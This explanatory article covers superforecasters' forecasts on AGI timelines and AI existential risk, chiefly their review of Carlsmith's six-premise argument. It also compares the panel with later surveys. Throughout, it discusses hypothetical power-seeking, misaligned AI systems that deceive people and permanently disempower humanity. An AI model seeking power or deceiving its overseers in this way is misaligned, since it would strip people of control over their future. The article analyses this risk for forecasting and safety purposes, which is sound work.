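# Good Judgment superforecasters' forecasts on AGI timelines and AI risk

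## Who the superforecasters are and who paid for their AI forecasts

Good Judgment Inc. is a consulting firm that sells probability forecasts made by people it calls Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range prediction. In 2022 and 2023, a panel of them estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AGI loosely means AI that could do more or less any mental work a person can, though each study defines it differently. The panel's main task was to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had split the risk into six premises and given each a probability. Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the panel put it at 1%.

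How far anyone should move toward the panel's forecast depends on the forecasters' track record and the time spans it covers. Capitalized, "Superforecaster" is Good Judgment's trademark for its own professionals. In lower case, the word covers anyone with a similar track record, including the people a separate organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruits for its own surveys of AI risk.

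### The tournament

The label "superforecaster" comes from a contest funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). From 2011 to 2015, IARPA paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of world events, as Mellers, McCoy and colleagues recount in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023). *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* gives one early question as a sample: who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012? Another question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

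The winning group was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran at the University of Pennsylvania. They recruited thousands of volunteers online. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the volunteers as well educated and forty years old on average, with 83% men and 74% US citizens. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2%, named them superforecasters, and put them on teams together for the following year.

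About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of the volunteers, kept their status from one year to the next. Luck alone would also produce a top 2%, but only about 2% of that group would stay in it the following year. Kokotajlo reports that, across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65.

Good Judgment's account, *The First Championship Season*, survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki. It reports that the simple median of forecasts from five twelve-person superforecaster teams was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. IARPA then ended the competition and kept only the Good Judgment Project for the last two years. Mellers and colleagues correctly write that they won the tournament in each of its four years, but by the firm's account they had no rival university teams in the last two.

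### The Brier score

"More accurate" here means a lower Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over many forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain but wrong scores 1.

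IARPA used the original version of the rule, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer and so doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions. By Kokotajlo's arithmetic, someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on this scale, which was roughly a middle-ranking score in the tournament. Doug Lorch, the best individual of the second year, scored 0.14, close to the score of someone who says 93% and is right 93% of the time.

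The scoring rule distinguishes poorly between small probabilities, which matters for AI risk. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 5%, and the event does not occur, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025 on the simpler scale. That difference is too small to stand out from chance variation in an ordinary set of questions. Learning which forecaster was better calibrated would require a long run of comparable cases. No such run exists for existential catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to score the forecasts after one. The tournament also provides little evidence about forecasters' accuracy at such low probabilities. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

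### How Good Judgment combines forecasts

The project's experiments tested which ways of working improved forecasts. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of roughly 10 to 15, and the teams did better in all four years. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The researchers later attributed more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and the grouping of top performers to reduced noise, which is random variation in how people turn a hunch into a number. They had expected reduced bias to play a bigger part.

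Pooling forecasts removes more of that scatter. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular participants' pooled forecasts. When large crowds worked separately, the project also pushed their average forecast away from 50%, reasoning that each person had evidence the others lacked. Superforecaster teams did not need this adjustment because they had already shared what they knew.

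The AI project followed the same pattern. Forecasters first answered a survey on their own, and many wrote a review of Carlsmith's report to accompany their forecasts. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where Superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Others added forecasts there too. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round. The group's forecast on each question is the panel median, the middle value of everyone's latest probabilities.

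A median protects the result from one eccentric answer, but it also hides disagreement. If five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% while the mean is above 9%. A panel with a median of 1% can therefore include a minority who are seriously worried, so it is worth looking at the individual forecasts too.

### How far ahead the record reaches

Most of IARPA's questions closed between a month and a year after they opened. Superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. But the panel's AI questions run to 2070 and in one case to 2200, and nobody has scored superforecasters over periods nearly that long.

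Kokotajlo quotes a passage from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* in which Tetlock saw no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious." In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by about five years out.

Tetlock has since found some evidence of long-range forecasting skill. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to forecasts that experts and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy on both fell as forecasts looked further ahead. However, Tetlock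 and colleagues had deliberately picked variables that change slowly and have known antecedents, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they concede that the samples were small and the schedule was rushed. None of the participants was a superforecaster, because the forecasts predate the term. AGI is also very different from these variables, since it would be a new technology with no earlier instances to count.

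People tend to underestimate how fast an annual risk accumulates, according to the same paper. If an event has probability f in each year and the years are independent, its probability over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% annual risk becomes 63.4% over a century. Forecasting whether something will happen "by 2070" or "by 2200" requires this kind of cumulative judgement, though there is little reason to expect the annual risk from AI to stay constant.

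The superforecasters' views on AI may still be worth considering, because their accuracy in the tournament carried over from one region and type of question to another. This led Kokotajlo to think that they had general truth-finding skills rather than just a knack for geopolitics. But the training principle most clearly associated with good forecasts was using comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before and then adjusting, and people who disagree about AGI tend to disagree about what to compare it to. One superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware was fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies was very hard to predict.

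Long-range forecasts are difficult to score even after their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy points out in an essay that old forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and that a quantity measured reliably today may have no reliable measure decades later. The panel's record on short-range questions is therefore good evidence of careful, calibrated thinking but weak evidence that a particular number for 2070 is right.

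### Who paid for the AI forecasts

The project's original funder was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund started the review of Carlsmith's report in 2022. That September it also announced an AI Worldview Prize, with awards from $15,000 to $1.5 million, chiefly for analysis that would change the fund's own probability estimates about AGI and AI catastrophe.

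Good Judgment was also to select a panel of superforecaster judges for the Future Fund's prize. They would read a subset of the entries and identify anyone the fund had wrongly passed over, and their recommendation could lead to an award of $200,000 or more. Beckstead, who announced the competition for the fund, said the panel was included because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that the spending was a mistake. He conceded that superforecasters had shown superior records only on shorter-term events. He presented them, probably rightly, as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people" rather than as experts on the year 2070.

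The jury seems never to have had prizes to award. FTX filed for bankruptcy during the competition, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that payment now looked very unlikely.

Open Philanthropy took over the review of Carlsmith's report, with a contract of $231,000. It asked the reviewers for their own predictions on Carlsmith's questions and for forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential. The review was out by 19 October 2023, according to a note on its page. Open Philanthropy has also hired Good Judgment on other subjects. Its grants list includes $75,500 for COVID-19 forecasts and $150,000 for forecasts on H5N1 bird flu.

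Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, so the funder was paying outsiders to assess its own employee's report. The forecasters' estimate of the headline risk was five times lower than his, which makes it hard to believe that they leaned toward agreeing with him. The funder's influence over the questions is a more serious concern. Carlsmith had written the six premises, and the forecasters filled in a survey very similar to the one that earlier reviewers of the report had received. Forecasters who would have divided the problem differently had to work with his premises.

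Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2026, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Carlsmith has left to join the AI company Anthropic, according to Forethought, a research organisation he has endorsed.

### FutureFirst and Good Judgment Open

The AI review was commissioned, and its results are public. Good Judgment's regular product is FutureFirst, a subscription service that shows clients its Superforecasters' probabilities on more than 70 current questions. The forecasters come from a network of nearly 200. Good Judgment updates the probabilities daily and adds commentary, reports and a data feed that clients can plug into their own models. It does not appear to have published any FutureFirst probabilities on AI questions.

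The service now has cheaper competition from AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, its running comparison of the two. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a month later AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

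In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objects that the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench is two years old and that the newer models answer different questions. He wants a contest on the same questions at the same time. The Metaculus tournament meets that condition, but the humans in it were not Good Judgment's teams, and Hatch insists that Superforecasting refers to a team process rather than individual talent. His objection is fair but narrow, and the contest he proposes would settle little about AGI unless it ran for decades.

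Anyone can forecast on the firm's free public site, Good Judgment Open. The firm also recruits Superforecasters there, and candidates must answer at least 100 questions on the site before it will consider certifying them. Some of the site's questions are about AI. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) concerned the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems on abstract reasoning puzzles. The crowd's final forecast gave a 54% probability to a winning score of at least 20% but less than 30%, and the winning score was in that range. Only 17 people took part, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions.

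In February 2026, Good Judgment Open posted a question on the highest score any model would reach by 18 December on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. The best score at the time was 38.3%. An early crowd forecast gave a 45% chance of a top score between 55% and 65%, and no chance of 75% or more. Anyone can sign up to forecast on the site, so these numbers don't indicate what the firm's professional forecasters tell paying clients.

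## The forecast on Carlsmith's six premises

The panel's 1% forecast covers one route to disaster, in which people build highly capable AI systems and permanently lose control of them. It excludes other dangers, such as people using obedient AI to seize power. Carlsmith (2021) hoped that the six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* would help people who disagreed with him say exactly where.

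### The argument

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system is advanced in that it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It plans in that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware in that it models the world well enough to predict what it could do if it had power over people. A chess program plans, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the game.

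Carlsmith expects such systems to have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. His six premises all carry the deadline of 2070:

1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to use.
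4. **High-impact failures:** some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The figure for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

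Carlsmith gave the timelines premise 65%, drawing on his own forecast of AI progress and on research at Open Philanthropy. He gave the incentives premise 80%, because planning and awareness of the wider world would help with many jobs people want AI to do, though collections of narrow systems might do those jobs instead. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But he gave the alignment difficulty premise 40%, because developers may only need a system that avoids seeking power in the circumstances it actually meets, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release.

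Carlsmith put the probability of high-impact failures at 65%. He thought smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, but that some developers would be careless and others would feel pressure to keep up with them. He put disempowerment at 40%, noting that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He put catastrophe at 95% but admitted that he had not thought about it much.

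The product is 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 5%. When Carlsmith used low and high guesses for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that break one of the premises, such as someone building APS systems out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six numbers in the report unchanged. When the superforecasters began a few months later, his estimate was therefore at least ten times their 1%.

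### Where the panel disagreed

Twenty-one Superforecasters, ten of whom described themselves as AI experts, took part in the solo round in 2022, and another twelve joined for the team discussion. Good Judgment dates the final forecasts to 6 April 2023, while Carlsmith dates them to May.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of solo forecasts, 2022 | Final panel median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
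| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The panel gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplied together, the probabilities for those three premises come to 42% for the panel and 21% for him. But the panel thought failures were less likely to follow, which nearly cancels out that difference. Its medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 14% from Carlsmith's numbers.

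So the two sides roughly agree about the chance of a very expensive accident but disagree about whether humanity would recover from it. They differ most on disempowerment, which the panel puts at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. Replacing only his disempowerment figure with the panel's cuts his total from 5% to 0.6%. Doing the same for either high-impact failures or catastrophe cuts it only to about 2%.

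The catastrophe premise requires a different kind of judgement because whether a future run by AI would be a disaster depends on what someone values as well as on what that future is like. Carlsmith regards it as substantially a question of ethics. In the solo round, the median answer was 20% among the self-described AI experts and 96.5% among the others. A gap that large suggests that the two groups understood the question differently or had different values, and a good record of predicting elections doesn't help much in resolving either difference. Replacing the panel's 40% for this premise with 95% would still leave the product of its medians at only 0.5%, so this premise isn't what makes the panel's forecast low.

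The changes between rounds are harder to interpret. The medians for disempowerment and catastrophe fell sharply, yet the median overall estimate tripled. Some forecasters may have persuaded others, but the panel also grew by more than half, and the medians alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the overall estimate

Multiplying the median solo forecasts for the six premises gives three times the median overall estimate, and multiplying the median final forecasts gives a fifth of it. These figures can differ without any arithmetic error, because the median of the forecasters' individual products need not equal the product of their median forecasts.

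Suppose three people forecast two premises. One says 90% and 10%, one says 50% and 50%, and one says 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 50%, and the two medians multiply to 25%. But multiplying each person's forecasts gives 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. The product of the medians can also be lower than the median product. If the three people instead say 20% and 100%, 100% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, the medians multiply to 4%, while the median product is 20%.

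The solo forecasts are public, so readers can check how much this matters. Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a single number for the overall risk. Multiplying together each of these forecasters' six probabilities gives a median of about 0.2%, close to the 0.3% they stated. Different forecasters were skeptical about different premises, which taking a median for each premise hides. The public spreadsheet has no individual forecasts for the final round, so the 1% can't be checked this way.

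About two thirds of the eighteen forecasters gave an overall estimate that matched the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Some of the others gave estimates far from that product. AI Expert 9 gave the premises 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall risk at 15%. AI Expert 4's probabilities multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. These forecasters may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude, distrusted the multiplication, or made a mistake.

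### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, makes a reasonable objection to multiplying the premises' probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that splitting a claim into many steps tends to produce a number that is much too low, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People like to sound suitably uncertain, so they give each step something near 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

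Soares's remedy is to take the conditions seriously. If several unlikely steps have already happened, they probably have a common cause, which should make the later steps look much more likely. For example, by the time misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, developers have already failed to align it and ignored or missed the warnings, and those failures are evidence about how well they would handle the next stage.

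Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. His report includes a three-premise version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions, so the agreement proves little. He also offered a version phrased in terms of survival, which came to about 95%. Soares objected that this version lets humanity survive if any one of several things goes right. One could equally say that survival needs several things to go right together, such as enough time, an easy technical problem and competent researchers. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

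In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith reasonably pointed out that some claims really do require many things to happen. For example, the probability of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, should be tiny. He also said that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. He conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied, and he was considering changing that premise.

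The fallacy probably explains little of the gap between the pessimists and the panel. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, a difference of eight percentage points. The panel's medians also multiply to far less than 1 in 64, and forecasters who were merely hedging on every step would have produced a higher number. The 5% for disempowerment is a confident answer, but it is unclear whether the forecasters had fully imagined the world that premise assumes. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating the risk directly, but most of the solo estimates match the products, so there were few independent direct estimates to compare.

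### How much the forecasters differed

The eighteen numerical solo estimates of overall risk ranged from zero to 15%. Thirteen were below 1%, and the other five were 5% or higher. The mean was 2.6%, about ten times the median. Three other forecasters didn't give a single number and instead wrote "Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%".

Forecasters who called themselves AI experts did not give clearly different total estimates from the rest. Their median was about 0.15%, compared with 0.35% among the others who gave numerical answers, and three of the five most worried forecasters were self-described experts. The experts thought high-impact failures were less likely, with a median of 13.5% compared with 40%, but the two groups nearly agreed on the probability of disempowerment.

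Seventeen of the 21 made their reviews public. The four who declined include two of the five who put the risk at 5% or more, so the public reviews somewhat underrepresent the higher estimates.

### The outside reviewers

Before Good Judgment's project, Open Philanthropy had asked other people to review the report, and twelve let it publish their estimates. The estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. "AI experts" is a loose description of the group, since at least four are academic philosophers, including David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate. Others worked on AI or AI safety. Eli Lifland, who gave 30%, belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research on good forecasting practices drew heavily on the Good Judgment Project, gave 65%.

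Soares answered with a different breakdown, but the other eleven reviewers mostly gave a number for each premise. Their medians were 65% for timelines, 80% for incentives, 57.5% for alignment difficulty, 65% for high-impact failures, 50% for disempowerment and 85% for catastrophe. These are close to Carlsmith's numbers, but the disempowerment median is ten times the panel's. The outside reviewers had read the same argument, so the report's wording is unlikely to explain the panel's low figure. However, the reviewers weren't a random sample, and several already worked on AI risk.

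Some of them were as skeptical as the superforecasters. One, Aschenbrenner (2021), put the overall risk at 0.5% in *Alignment report reviewer questions* and explained in detail why he thought disempowerment was unlikely. He expected a misaligned system to emerge in a world full of other capable AIs, where competition would hold it in check much as it does powerful companies and governments. People could also use force, for instance by sending the navy to stop chip shipments or firing missiles at data centers. He thought AI would need either a sudden leap in ability or a great many systems deceiving people in the same way for years to overcome these obstacles.

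Carlsmith answered that people constantly compete with one another, yet chimpanzees still have no say in their own fate. Rival AI systems could likewise keep each other in check while humans lost power to all of them. The systems would not need to conspire, because if nobody had worked out how to align APS systems, everyone's would be misaligned. He accepted that humans might stay competitive by using narrower tools and controlling computing power, but he regarded this as a temporary fix.

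Carlsmith has the stronger argument about competition, that it makes a single AI dictator less likely but doesn't guarantee humans a share of power. The premise only covers the period up to 2070, though, so a temporary fix that lasted until then would make it false. A forecaster could therefore give disempowerment by 2070 a low probability and still be seriously worried about what comes afterwards.

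Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the report much clearer than most writing on the subject but struggled to picture "permanent disempowerment". Extinction clearly counts, as does rule by machines that ignore people. He was less sure about a world dominated by digital copies of human minds that came about through voluntary trade, and Carlsmith agreed that this case was borderline. Garfinkel also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument, and he put the overall risk at 0.4%. If forecasters had different outcomes in mind, some of the spread in their disempowerment forecasts comes from how they interpreted the term.

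### Carlsmith's response

When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved only somewhat toward the panel's forecasts. The arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions without arguments he found persuasive. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

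His doubt about long-range questions is well founded, because the forecasters have been tested only over short time spans. His complaint about their arguments is weaker. As he himself suggested, successful forecasters may be no better than others at finding considerations, but better at judging how much each one should count. That skill would improve their forecasts but barely show in their written reviews, so a forecaster could write an unpersuasive review and still forecast well.

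The panel's makeup may also justify moving further. Carlsmith acknowledged in the report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it, and that this probably influenced his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct. Good Judgment chose its panel for forecasting skill, so the panel offered a check from outside that circle. Carlsmith reasoned that since a higher forecast from the panel would have made him more worried, a lower one had to make him at least a little less worried. But he had expected a low forecast, so it justified only a small change.

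Carlsmith's view doesn't seem to have changed much since. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with his earlier figure of more than 10% or the panel's 1%.

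## When superforecasters expect AGI

Good Judgment's panel reviewed Carlsmith's premises and also answered three questions about when AGI will exist and one about how dangerous it will be. These questions closely follow the propositions in the Future Fund's prize competition. Beckstead had published his own probabilities for those propositions. He described his probabilities as fair betting odds and said they weren't necessarily the views of the fund's whole team.

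| | Panel median, 2023 | Beckstead, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 12% | 20% |
| AGI by 1 January 2070 | 40% | not given |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 60% |
| If AGI exists by 2070, extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control of it | 6% (by 2200) | 15% (no end date) |

The definition of AGI is demanding. For every job a human can do, some computer program must be able to do it for $25 an hour or less, though different jobs can use different programs. Beckstead imagined whole companies with AI managers and AI workers. His version also counted AI that changed the world as much as such programs would, even if people kept a few jobs such as giving emotional support. AI that caused human extinction would count automatically.

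Beckstead gave no figure for 2070, but his description of his forecast allows an estimate. He spread the 60% over the years to 2100, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end. If the yearly probability falls linearly from about 1.03% in late 2022 to half that in 2100, the total is 20% by 2043, as he said, and about 41% by 2070. So he and the panel disagreed about the next two decades but very little about the rest of the century.

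The panel and the fund disagreed more about the risk than about the timing. The fund had offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its 15% down to 7%, and the panel's 6% is past that threshold. The panel's 12% for AGI by 2043 is slightly above the 10% needed for a prize on that question. By the fund's own standards, only the difference on risk was large enough to matter for its grants. The panel's end date of 2200 probably explains little of that difference, since it leaves at least 130 years for things to go wrong.

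### Whether the panel's answers fit together

The panel gave an 80% chance that building APS systems would be feasible by 2070, twice the chance it gave AGI. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith notes that the two forecasts are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap.

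Some gap is reasonable because AGI has to exist and do every job, including manual ones, at a low price, whereas APS systems only have to be feasible and beat the best humans at some important tasks. Almost any world with AGI would also have feasible APS systems, so the panel's forecasts imply about a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. AGI could take longer if APS systems become feasible only shortly before 2070 or if robots lag behind software.

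It's harder to reconcile with the clause about equally profound transformations. Beckstead thought that AI able to automate science and technology would probably count as AGI, and scientific research is one of the tasks that can qualify a system as APS. I think many panelists took "any job" fairly literally. They may also have understood "APS system" in different ways, since their individual estimates of the chance that such systems would be feasible ranged from 5% to more than 90%.

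The risk forecasts are easier to reconcile. A 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% risk if it exists multiply to 2.4%, compared with the panel's 1% for catastrophe by 2070. The figures differ mainly because only the 1% forecast requires the catastrophe to happen by 2070. If developers built AGI in 2065 and lost control of it in 2090, the disaster would count only toward the 2.4%. The panel put 28 of its 40 percentage points for AGI by 2070 in the years after 2043, so if AGI did arrive by 2070, it would most likely arrive less than three decades before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

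The forecasts also cover different routes to disaster. The 1% covers only cases where all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, while the 6% covers any loss of control of AGI. The 1% includes catastrophes from APS systems that can't do every job, but Beckstead's definition would count those systems as AGI anyway, because it includes any AI that drastically limits humanity's future. If the panel followed that definition, the whole 1% is part of the 2.4%, and the other 1.4 percentage points are for later catastrophes and other routes. The 2.4% is only a product of medians, but it is consistent with the 1%.

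The 2.4% figure covers only AGI that arrives by 2070, so it isn't the panel's total risk from AGI up to 2200. The panel gave another 20 percentage points of probability to AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100. If the same 6% risk applied to those cases, the total would be 3.6%, though the panel didn't make that forecast. The panel's 1% figure also leaves out everything after 2070, so it isn't the superforecasters' overall estimate of AI risk.

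### How much the wording matters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about advanced AI in several ways in 2022, during its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and in a survey afterwards. The medians below come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute. "All experts" includes specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war.

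| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| World growth above 15% in a year by 2100 (follow-up survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |

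The first three rows depend on the judgment of Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, rather than on a fixed test. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The follow-up survey defined AGI much as the Future Fund did, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as that would. "Transformative AI" meant any scenario in which the world's real GDP in one year was more than 15% above its previous annual high.

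Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2070. That is three times their estimate for AGI by that date in the follow-up survey and eleven times their estimate for transformative AI. Part of the spread makes sense because Bostrom might recognize AGI in a laboratory long before it took over most jobs, and economic growth of 15% would also need factories, energy and government approval. The groups also differed, since only about thirty superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 for the survey.

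The last two rows of the table are inconsistent. Both concern growth above 15%, so the probability by 2100 must be at least as high as the probability by 2070. Yet every group gave the later date a lower probability, and the AI experts' answer fell by two thirds. The label "transformative AI" probably made people think of something easier to achieve than the definition they were given. The answers about AGI had a similar problem. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

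Differences in wording don't fully explain the gaps between forecasts. Good Judgment's panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance under nearly the same definition that produced 13% in the follow-up survey. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, with no teamwork and no reward for accuracy. The panel had worked through Carlsmith's report, discussed the questions and had until spring 2023 to take the release of ChatGPT into account. Any of these could account for the difference, as could the choice of forecasters, so neither number can be taken as the view of superforecasters in general.

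Superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than other forecasters did, and differences in definition can't explain the gap. When the XPT closed, the crowd on Metaculus expected AGI in 2028 under one definition and 2040 under a stricter one. Hadshar notes that the XPT's test for advanced AI was between the two in difficulty. The superforecasters' median, however, was 2060. In their written rationales, some teams doubted that making models larger would keep improving them, worried about a shortage of training data, or thought the last steps toward AGI would be the hardest. Some also thought Metaculus forecasts tended to be too optimistic about AI.

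Samotsvety, a group that includes some superforecasters, gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Its 20-year figure is well above the 12% that Good Judgment's panel gave for 2043, which shows that people with good forecasting records can disagree widely about AGI. The group acknowledges that recruiting through friends made it lean somewhat toward effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, though this doesn't make its forecast wrong.

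### The newest forecasts

The most recent superforecaster dates for AGI appear to come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both superforecasters and experts, with median years of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

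LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The year 2047 is the midpoint of the 80% of cases in which the panelists agree this century, so it corresponds to roughly a 40% chance of AGI overall, not the 50% at which superforecasters would consider it as likely as not. Assuming agreement this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% and 60%, which puts the experts' overall even-odds date in the late 2050s.

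Three years earlier, Good Judgment's panel had reached 40% only in 2070, 23 years later than LEAP's superforecasters, but LEAP's definition is easier to meet in several respects. It leaves out physical work, which might require much better robots, and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks. Its cost limit is also looser for any job that pays more than $5 an hour. A forecaster who expected AI to master office work in the 2040s and plumbing in the 2060s could have given both answers without changing their mind.

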